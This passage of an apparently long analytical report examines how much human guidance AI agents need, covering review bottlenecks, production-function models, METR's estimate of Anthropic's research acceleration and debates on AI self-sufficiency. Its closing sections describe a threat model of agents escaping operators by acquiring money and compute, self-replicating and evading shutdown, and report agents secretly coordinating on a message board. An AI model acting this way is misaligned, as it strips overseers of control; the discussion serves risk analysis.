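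A larger N isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that making a robot slower raises N without getting any more done. They also describe a robot that could work alone for a long time if its user described the world and the goal in formal logic, but writing that description might take so long that a simpler robot would have been better. Long specifications for coding agents involve the same trade-off.

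It is hard to measure I for coding agents. The formula requires times from people who run several agents at once, but when METR (2026) had developers record how long they spent on each task, it judged that group's times unreliable.

### When checking grows with output

The formula seems to promise unlimited fan-out. If N rises from two hours to 40 and I stays at 10 minutes, one person can look after 241 agents. But an agent that has worked for 40 hours has usually produced far more to check than one that has worked for two. Suppose each interaction takes a fixed time c plus a share r of the time the agent has been running:

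I = c + rN

The number of agents per person is then 1 + N/(c + rN). As N grows, c matters less and less, and the number approaches but never exceeds

(1 + r) / r

If r is 5%, which means three minutes of checking for every hour of running, the limit is 21.

| Time each agent works alone | Agents per person if I is always 10 minutes | Agents per person if I is 4 minutes plus 5% of N |
| --- | --- | --- |
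| 2 hours | 13 | 13 |
| 8 hours | 49 | 18 |
| 40 hours | 241 | 20 |
| No limit | No limit | 21 |

Increasing an agent's time horizon from two hours to eight lets one person support five more agents, while increasing it from 40 hours to forever adds less than one. Longer time horizons therefore help a lot at first and then hardly at all, unless checking also becomes quicker. In August, OpenAI's researchers had 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, far below a limit of 21, though they also had plenty of other work to do.

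Faster agents don't raise the total output one person can support. If an agent works twice as fast, an hour of running produces twice as much to check, so r doubles to 10% and the limit falls from 21 agents to 11. The 11 faster agents produce about as much as the 21 slower ones did. The total depends on how long each unit of output takes to check, as did the clinic's limit of 400 features a week.

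A company can reduce that time by having software check the work, as Bun's tests did for the rewrite, or by using agents that make fewer mistakes, so that people can check less closely. It can also check only a sample. An owner who reads 100 of an agent's replies to clients can estimate its error rate about as well whether it sent 1,000 replies or 100,000. If people can sample, checking time grows more slowly than output and the limit disappears. Sampling works for large numbers of similar, separate results, but much less well for a single program, where one bad decision in an unread file can spoil the rest.

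Or the company can check less and risk missing errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that work needs and the oversight it gets. Automated research could narrow this gap through better monitoring tools and detailed logs. It could also widen the gap, because faster research creates more to review and people who no longer do the work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. In that case r would go up as the agents improved.

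### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

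People's capacity to review this code grew much more slowly.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The first two rows show growth relative to early 2025. Together with the fourth, they imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds overall but only 11% per reviewer. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

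Attention did run short, and careful human review per person hardly grew, but output still increased. If the company had required the same amount of human review for every change, and each reviewer had done as much as before, volume could have grown only 1.5-fold. It grew 3.1-fold because the company lowered r in the fan-out model by using AI reviewers and, towards the end, approving some changes automatically.

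Whether that was a real saving depends on what the missing reviews would have caught. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the old reviews were mostly a formality, the company saved time without losing quality. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company could check for missed problems by having experienced engineers review a random sample of automatically approved changes and count the serious faults.

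There were also signs of a queue. After adjusting for size, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. That is roughly consistent with the queueing table for a busy reviewer, though harder changes could also explain it.

One company with unlimited AI budgets may not be typical, but code review is also limited in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. For pull requests from "fleet operators", developers who run many agents, the rate was below 30%. The rate for the same developers was already about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so some of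 the difference comes from who they are and where they work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without any explicit review, and that contributors who didn't own the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members.

### More code than releases

Merged code is only an intermediate product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. With a 180% increase, each release involved about twice as much coding activity as before.

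Most of the gain must be lost somewhere between writing code and releasing it. Review is an obvious candidate, but so are testing, deciding what to release, and waiting for other teams. Some of the extra code may also be worth very little. Developers with agents often build things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for watching a project's progress, and these count as activity but don't bring a release closer. The figures therefore show that coding was only one of several limits, but not that review was the main one.

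He and his colleagues counted pull requests, so a similar gap could exist at their company. It might have doubled its merged changes per developer without coming close to doubling what it delivered to customers.

### An economic model of the floor

Economists have a formula for production that needs two inputs, which can describe people and agents working together:

Y = [aA^p + (1 − a)H^p]^(1/p)

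Y is output, A is agent work, H is human work, and a is the weight of agent work, between 0 and 1. The number p can be anything up to 1, and lower values mean that agent work is harder to substitute for human work. When p is 0, the formula becomes Y = A^a × H^(1 − a), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas form.

The table shows output with a at 0.9. The last row removes the people.

| Agent work | Human work | p = −1 | p = 0 | p = 0.5 |
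| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 9.2 | 63 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 4,000 | 8,100 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8,100 |

When p is below 0, output cannot exceed (1 − a)^(1/p) times H, however much agent work is available. With a at 0.9 and p at −1, the limit is 10H, so human input per output can fall by at most 90%. When p is 0, human input per output falls towards zero but never reaches it, since nothing is made without people. When p is above 0, there is no limit, and agents can produce output alone. The sign of p therefore determines which of the three long-run possibilities for h applies. The review limit is an extreme case with a very negative p, because every unit of output needs its own fixed amount of checking.

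As in the earlier halving example, the cases are hard to tell apart at first. A tenfold increase in agent work raises output to between 5.3 and 8.7, depending on the case, and the difference becomes obvious only at about 100 times the original amount of agent work.

Aghion, Jones and Jones used a version of this formula in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) to study an economy made up of many tasks. They argued that essential tasks that are hard to improve, which economists call weak links, can hold back growth even if machines become extremely good at everything else.

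Automating a weak link raises the limit. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take a person an hour. If agents take over nine of them, a person can finish at most ten jobs in ten hours, up from one, because each job still needs an hour of human work. If agents then take over half of the last task, the limit doubles to 20. In the formula, automation increases a. When p is −1, increasing a from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the limit from 10H to 100H.

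A floor measured today may therefore reflect only how people and agents divide the work today. A permanent floor would require some essential task that agents never take over. Automation can also create human tasks, such as reviewing agents' code, so the limit won't necessarily rise with every improvement.

Data from one period rarely determine the sign of p. The largest effects in the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang fit the formula with p = 0 and a weight of about 0.25 on coding activity, which would let releases grow without limit as agents write more code. The same effects fit equally well with p = −1 and a weight of 0.36, but then releases could never rise by more than about 56%.

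### What Anthropic's code output implies

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a recent note, Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, asked how much more a researcher achieves with that increase (Kwa, 2026). The note gives Kwa's personal opinion, which others at METR dispute. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI doesn't help with the rest of their work, and that they divide their time in whatever way gets the most done.

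The answer is about 2.8 times as much for a wide range of p, because two effects almost cancel out. If code replaces other work easily, researchers will have moved most of their time into coding, so AI needs to have made each hour of coding only about five times as productive to yield eight times the code. If code replaces other work poorly, they will have moved time out of coding, so each hour must have become over 20 times as productive.

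| | p = −1 | p = 0 | p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code per hour of coding | 23 times | 8 times | 4.8 times |
| Share of time now spent coding | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| Total research output | 2.75 times | 2.83 times | 2.91 times |
| Most that faster coding could ever achieve | 4 times | No limit | No limit |

The first three rows are Kwa's, and the last follows from the same formula. Researchers have already had most of the benefit that faster coding can bring if p is −1, but have only begun to benefit if p is 0 or 0.5. The gain in research output is almost the same in both cases, so measuring it gives little evidence about whether there is a floor. The share of time spent coding would be much better evidence, and Anthropic could measure it with a simple time survey.

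Kwa's calculation rules out the strictest kind of floor, in which every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, the amount of code could at most have doubled, because researchers had only twice as much time for the other work. Kwa also considers values of p much below −1 implausible, since they would mean that Anthropic's researchers hardly code at all.

But lines of code are a poor measure of research. In a METR trial with early-2025 models, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers the gain to about 2 in a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code. People may also write code because it has become fun, or because it now takes almost no effort. Kwa weighs these problems and arrives at a central estimate of about 2.5.

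### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR was able to look at research results instead of the amount of code. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a team inside the company between August and October 2026, which put in roughly as many hours as 2.5 full-time staff would have. The team interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data on models, computing power, headcount and AI use.

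METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on tasks with clear specifications about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain it.

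Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not carry over to more complex work. The contrast between METR's horizons and OpenAI's own records is a good reason to take this concern seriously.

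Anthropic redacted key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the assessment's most important finding on the question of a floor, because a p below 0 would eventually show up as a bottleneck in the work people still do. It is also among the hardest findings for outsiders to check.

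There are reasons to trust METR's judgment anyway. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, which makes them less likely to have read it into ambiguous data. Still, the public can verify only the benchmark trend, which doesn't by itself show how much human work went into the improvement.

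### Cotra's tenfold estimate

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) starts from METR's twofold figure and argues in three steps that AI now speeds up human research labour at Anthropic about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. AI has sped up the work on algorithms but not the growth of training compute, so algorithmic progress must have accelerated by more than total progress. If training compute used to supply a third of all progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total rate. If it supplied half, they would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figure and AI's share in it.

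Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas formula in which the two matter about equally. Under that formula, doubling the pace of progress by adding only labour takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of acceleration, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, but calls this figure very uncertain.

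Squaring makes the result sensitive to METR's estimate. The table repeats the first two steps for different values of that estimate, assuming AI caused all the acceleration.

| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 3.7 to 4.6 | 14 to 21 |

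The Cobb–Douglas assumption matters just as much. It sets p at 0, which means that more labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. With p at −1 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could more than double the pace of algorithmic research on a fixed supply of compute, so a 2.5-fold acceleration would be impossible. If METR measured the acceleration correctly and AI caused it, compute must be less of a bottleneck than that. Cotra's conclusion could be wrong in either direction, but the data are evidence against a low limit on how much extra labour can speed up research.

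Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which agrees well with the estimate. But people are bad at judging their own speed-up. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also thought the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, because of its sample size and the way the questions were framed.

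Anthropic's own automation figures also make a tenfold speed-up look hard to achieve. Claude does or helps with more than 90% of the company's research and development, so people do less than 10% alone. Suppose that share is 8% and research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. AI would then have to make the rest of the work 46 times as fast to speed up research tenfold. If people do only 2% alone, the rest would have to be about 12 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up is therefore possible only if people do very little of the essential work unaided or can often skip the parts that AI hasn't sped up.

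Cotra's figure is about labour, and human input per unit of output depends on what counts as output. Cotra assumes that Anthropic's workforce has kept growing at about its old rate. If so, doubling the pace of model improvement means each unit of improvement takes roughly half the human time it would have on the old trend. That saving is much smaller than 90% because research also uses compute, which AI hasn't made more plentiful.

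People and agents made all of this progress together. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

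## Which human contributions could fall to zero

A bottleneck that exists in late 2026 may be gone by 2028, so records of how people guide agents now can't show which kinds of human input will always be necessary. Whether an input remains necessary depends on what it is and whether an agent could get it some other way. An agent might one day not need the receptionist to supply facts about the veterinary clinic, but it is hard to see how it could serve the clinic's owner without learning what the owner wants.

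### Missing facts and corrections

Better access to records could remove most requests for facts. Nobody at the clinic wrote down that only one vet treats reptiles, but the appointment book would show that the same vet saw every tortoise. Wider access alone might prevent up to a third of the stops that Claude made in Anthropic's usage records. Other facts are visible but unrecorded, such as the fact that the object Luna kept mistaking for a coaster was an electrical cover. An agent with a better camera, or a robot to send over, could have found that out itself.

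People may refuse to give that access. Pet owners could object to an agent that listens to every consultation, and the vet would then have to type in things the agent could have overheard. The vet's input would be needed to protect privacy, not because the agent was incapable.

The argument that agents will always need some human correction rests on the errors they fail to detect, which by definition need outside help. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report's view is that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely.

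But outside help can come from the consequences of a mistake as well as from a supervisor. A company staffed by people also makes mistakes that none of them notice, with nobody wiser above them to check. They find out when a customer complains or the cash runs short. Agents can learn from the same events. If they became as good as human staff at working out what had gone wrong, there would be no obvious need for a person to correct them.

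An agent can learn from its mistakes only when the consequences are tolerable. If the clinic's agent gets a drug dose wrong, the first visible sign may be a dog's death. Until a machine can reliably check doses beforehand, a person will have to do it. This minimum of human input could last a long time in medicine, but it isn't permanent.

People would still make some corrections even if agents never made mistakes, because those corrections are changes of mind. The receptionist who told the agent to use phone numbers instead of passwords may have discovered that preference only on seeing the login screen, in which case no earlier record could have contained it.

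### What people want

The best argument that human input can never reach zero is probably that an agent can't look up a decision its owner hasn't made yet. Suppose the clinic's owner decides next spring to take fewer new clients and go home earlier. The owner may not know they want this until the diary is full and they have no free evenings. However intelligent the agent is, it can't keep serving the owner well without learning about the decision, and that information has to come from the owner.

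Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief researcher, write in *Built for broad benefit* that a key long-term job for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". But they present this as part of a plan and don't argue that agents couldn't do the job.

One reply is that agents can infer a lot from behaviour. If the owner keeps blocking appointments after five o'clock, an agent can guess why without asking. The owner would have blocked them anyway, so learning from this adds no human time to the run.

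Behaviour is often ambiguous, though. The owner might be blocking those hours because a nurse is on leave. Behaviour also reveals preferences only among the options people already have. Nobody books a Sunday appointment at a clinic that closes on Sundays, so the booking records can't show whether clients would like one. The agent could test this by opening the clinic one Sunday, but someone would have to work that day. And people often do things they wish they didn't, so an agent that learned only from behaviour might keep helping them do those things.

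A second reply is that a short statement can direct a huge amount of work. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one design out of a million, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. At ten seconds per answer, that takes just over three minutes. Choosing from a thousand times as many designs takes only ten more answers. Real people are less efficient than this because they misunderstand questions and contradict themselves. The agent also has to know which questions would divide the options evenly. Still, the calculation shows that guidance doesn't have to grow in proportion to the work.

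If the owner spends an hour a month saying what has changed, and the agents' useful output doubles every year, human input per unit of output halves every year. It approaches zero but never reaches it, as in the economic model when p is 0.

Some human input is still needed when each piece of output has to suit a different person. One booking page can serve 2,000 clients after a single conversation with the clinic's owner. But if the clinic offers each client a personal care plan for their pet, and each client has to spend five minutes explaining what they can afford and what they can't face doing, 2,000 plans take 167 hours of clients' time. Adding more agents won't reduce that, but agents might reduce it by learning which answers usually go together. Many clients would also happily accept a standard plan, so five minutes could become one. But for some decisions, such as whether to put an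 old dog through another operation, most people would refuse to let an agent guess.

Judgments of quality raise the same problem when the standard is how people react. Claude couldn't hear the music it helped to make. A better model could, but whether people enjoy the music would still depend on the listeners. An agent could publish songs and see which ones people play again, and listening for pleasure wouldn't count as human input to the run. This is practical for songs because they cost little to publish, but an architect can't build ten hospitals to see which one patients prefer.

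All these arguments depend on the assumption that the output has to serve someone. Without that assumption, there is no minimum amount of human input. An agent that aims to make as many copies of itself as possible, or to increase a number in a bank account, can measure its own success without asking what anybody wants. By the definition used here, its useful output might be zero even though it would be very active.

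People might stop sending messages to an agent because it has learned to understand them extremely well, or because it no longer acts on what they want. The second case is dangerous, and a count of human messages can't distinguish it from the first. Altman and Pachocki warn against AI that becomes "untethered" from people's goals. A more mundane example is an agent that keeps pursuing a goal its owner has dropped. If a clinic closed and nobody told its agent, the agent might go on sending appointment reminders for years.

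### Input that people insist on

Human input is needed if removing it would make the output worse for the people the output is meant to serve. It is insisted on if someone requires it, as with some approvals, even though the output would be just as good without it.

As agents improve, an approval that was worth having can become one that a company merely insists on. Suppose each approval takes ten minutes, and one in every 10,000 proposed actions would cause $1 million of damage. If the approver catches every bad action, an approval saves $100 on average, so it is worth having as long as the approver's time costs less than $600 an hour. If agents improve until only one action in 10 million is that bad, an approval saves ten cents on average, which is less than ten minutes of the approver's time would cost.

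This change is hard to see in ordinary records, because almost every approval makes no difference in either case. If one action in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 1,000 approvals has about a 90% chance of containing no bad actions, and a manager who reviewed such a sample might conclude that the approver was unnecessary.

Sometimes people want a person involved for its own sake. *Sam Altman Softens Stance on AI Replacing Jobs* (Willing, 2026) reports that Altman told a business audience in Sydney that people will still want to do some kinds of work themselves, and are uncomfortable with AI handling certain tasks. If a family wants a person to conduct a funeral, the person is part of what they are paying for. Better agents won't change that, although the family's tastes might. This preference keeps the human contribution to funerals above zero, but it is unlikely to do the same for database software,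 whose buyers rarely care who wrote it.

Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that the approver pays attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. The report also cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after three months of working with AI. Approvers may therefore stop checking carefully and lose some of their ability to spot errors.

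If each approval shrinks from ten minutes to two seconds, human input falls by more than 99% while the rule stays in force. Something similar may have happened at the company He and colleagues studied, where approvals without comment roughly doubled. A law meant to secure more than a signature would have to require tests of approvers, such as occasionally giving them an action they should reject. The international report mentions a similar idea, the reliance drill, which organisations could use to find out whether their staff depend too heavily on AI.

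### Promises to keep people involved

In their June 2026 statement, Altman and Pachocki reject the idea of automating everything, because it "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous". These are reasons to insist on human input, but they don't imply that the work would go badly without it. Altman and Pachocki also say that people's role, which includes making trade-offs and taking responsibility, becomes more important as AI gets more capable, but they don't say how much time it would take.

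The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that eight months earlier, in October 2025, the company was aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI now says that by then AI may do "a significant fraction" of the research alongside its own staff. The Decoder considers it an open question whether the reasons for the change were technical or social. The new statement would be evidence that people are needed if OpenAI had found that autonomous research works badly, but if the company had only decided that such research is unwise, it would show just that OpenAI intends to keep people involved. Building "an automated AI researcher" is still the first of the three goals listed in the same post.

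Microsoft published a more detailed proposal in September. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page draft code meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide the company's models from 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) describes the draft as part of a growing concern across the industry. The draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

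Control of this kind requires almost no human time. A model that always accepts shutdown can run for years if nobody shuts it down. The rule about failing tasks would create some work, because a person may have to decide what to do after each failure, but the amount would depend on how often the rules prevented the model from completing a task. A company could therefore keep every promise in such a code while its human input per output fell almost to zero.

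Critics usually object that competition will weaken promises like these. Suppose human approvals make up a tenth of a firm's costs and its profit margin is 5%. A rival that drops the approvals can set its prices below the first firm's costs and still make a profit. The international report says that competitive pressure may force AI companies to trade off investment in reducing risks against faster product releases. Altman and Pachocki themselves call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape".

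A company may reduce human input even without pressure from competitors. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common after managers asked for twice the output, without anyone having to decide that review was worthless.

The objection is weaker when everyone has to follow the same rule. Automation does much of the flying on large airliners, but regulators still require two pilots, so no airline can undercut the others by removing one. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could coordinate AI companies and slow the most advanced development when necessary. That could remove the advantage of cutting corners, but it would require agreement between competing governments. Until something like it exists, a company's promise to keep people involved is good evidence of its current policy but weak evidence that it will keep them involved in the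 long term.

### When AI could maintain its own machines

An AI agent that needed no guidance would still run on chips that people made and electricity from power stations that people repair. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagree about when that might change. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep growing its population after a plague had killed every human. It would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, keep the power on, and build and repair the robots that did this work.

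Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and has a median forecast of 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Part of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about what holds robots back. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and Cotra suspects that these are not very useful mainly because their AI is poor. AI is improving fast, so that problem might go away without much new hardware. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out won't be economical, however good its AI is.

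Lee also argues that physical products spread slowly even when they work. Six years before the conversation, Lee tried a small Starship delivery robot and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, but predicting how long the last fraction of a per cent would take proved very hard. Lee expects that once a prototype humanoid robot matches a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable machines.

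Whether there will be enough robots depends as much on how long they last as on how many are needed. If factories make 10,000 this year and production doubles every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years. That would fit Cotra's view that an AI civilisation of reasonable size needs millions of bodies, but it is far below Lee's 100 million. Nearly all 10 million will still be working at the end if robots last ten years, but only about 100,000 will be if they last a week and nobody can repair them, because factories would make about 5 million in the tenth year, or roughly 100,000 a week.

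Unwritten knowledge could be another obstacle. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that they have never written down. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of that knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

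Profit may not be a strong enough motive to automate every job in the chip supply chain. Demand for AI chips is already straining the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so a way to build more factories would be very valuable. But Lee doubts that replacing the people inside a factory would make it run much faster. Asterisk's interviewer, Clara Collier, adds that chips depend on thousands of other products, and that nobody has a strong reason to fully automate the production of many of them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these jobs together, much as language models learned to write essays and code at around the same time.

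Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many physical jobs and hire a person for the rest. It is often cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and have somebody carry parts to it than to build a robot that can walk. The remaining work can keep people essential for a long time because it is spread over so many places. For example, if a mine in Chile occasionally needs a person to make a repair, that person has to be in Chile.

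The two agree that a weaker milestone would come much earlier. AI might run everything and make all the high-level decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces did whatever physical work it told them to. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. In this scenario, human guidance would already have fallen to zero, even though AI still needed human labor.

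Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today, and she would like somebody to track the number over time. The number matters because millions of people could stop an AI system by refusing to work for it, whereas a system that needs only a few hundred could manage with people it had coerced or persuaded.

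Neither forecast comes from a worked-out model. Lee's examples of slow progress are more concrete than anything Cotra offers in reply, but delivery robots never had as much funding as AI chips do. Cotra also thinks that superintelligent systems might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny machines based on biology, and the probability of that is very hard to estimate. Both would change their minds if trends in robotics went against their forecasts. Lee will watch how many robots there are, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired, while Cotra will watch how well robot hands improve and whether machines take over more of the steps in making chips and generating power.

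### Whether an agent could pay its own way

An agent might earn enough to rent computers from people long before AI can build a power station. Funding an agent needn't take much human time, since a donor could set up a fund in an afternoon and never think about it again. But if nobody wants to pay for an agent, it has to cover its own running costs, which limits what it can do.

Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours and a Weibull k of 0.7, and spends $20 on computing for each hour of skilled human work it attempts. It sells finished jobs in competition with people who charge $75 an hour. If it retries until it succeeds and every failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, its costs look like this:

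| Length of job | Attempts per success | Computing cost per success | Price a person would charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 hours | 1.3 | $260 | $750 |
| 40 hours | 2 | $1,600 | $3,000 |
| 160 hours | 6.2 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| 400 hours | 32 | $258,000 | $30,000 |

The prices are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The agent can make a profit on jobs that take about a week but would lose money on jobs that take a month. An agent that fails a job once also tends to fail it again, so the longer jobs probably cost more than these estimates. Even if computing were half the price, a 400-hour job would cost over four times what a person charges.

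Building a business from nothing may be one of these long jobs. If it takes the equivalent of 160 hours, the agent has a 16% chance of succeeding on each attempt. Ten independent attempts would give it an 83% chance of at least one success, but it would have to pay for the failures.

The business trials suggest that finding customers is an even bigger problem. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents earned nothing in a three-day trial, and their starting money would have run out after about two days if they had used it to pay for their own computing.

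This limit may not last. If horizons keep growing tenfold each year, an agent in late 2027 will succeed at half of its 400-hour jobs, and each success will cost about $16,000, well below what a person would charge. Running costs also don't limit an agent that steals computing or money, or one whose owner will accept a loss.

An agent that supports itself through honest sales still gets guidance from people, even when nobody sends it instructions, because customers show what they want by what they buy. Theft or a large enough gift would free the agent from that guidance, because it would no longer need customers. A very profitable agent might also be able to ignore its customers for a long time before its money ran out.

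Whether an agent can open its own accounts depends more on law and custom than on the agent's ability. Where the law requires a person to open an account, lawmakers may or may not ever remove the requirement. Even if they never do, an owner has to open each account only once, so the rule would add very little human time per unit of output.

### Agents without an operator

Safety researchers worry about an agent that keeps itself running after it escapes its operator or the operator loses track of it. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes an older version of OpenAI's safety framework, under which a model could reach the highest level of risk if it was able to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction".

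Such an agent would need more than the ability to work without guidance. It would have to get money and computing power, copy itself onto machines its operator didn't control, keep its access to them, and avoid people trying to shut it down. It would have to do all this for a long time without a fatal mistake. Inside Privacy's summary of the international report likewise ties loss of control to a combination of abilities, including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans.

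For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested some of these abilities in simplified, controlled environments. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did better at the early stages (getting computing and money) than at the later ones (copying themselves and keeping access). AISI cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to without being told. The results are more than a year old, and models have become much more capable since.

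Keeping access matters so much because it affects whether a population of agents grows or dies out. If each copy makes an average of 0.9 new copies before somebody shuts it down, one escaped agent will lead to about ten copies in total before the population dies out. If each makes 1.1, the population is likely to keep growing once it has survived the first few generations. A modest improvement in either detection or the agents could therefore determine whether an escape is a brief incident or a lasting problem.

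Agents have already acted outside their instructions for long periods. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents used a German wiki to coordinate, and *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did so for roughly two months.

An agent without an operator wouldn't have to be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, because people would keep repairing the power stations and data centres for their own reasons, and the agent would need only a small share of the computing. It also wouldn't have to produce anything that people want, so the best argument that some minimum of human guidance is necessary doesn't apply to it. The other requirements still apply. For example, if an agent runs entirely on its owner's account, it will stop as soon as the owner closes that account, even if it can write excellent software for a month without a single message.
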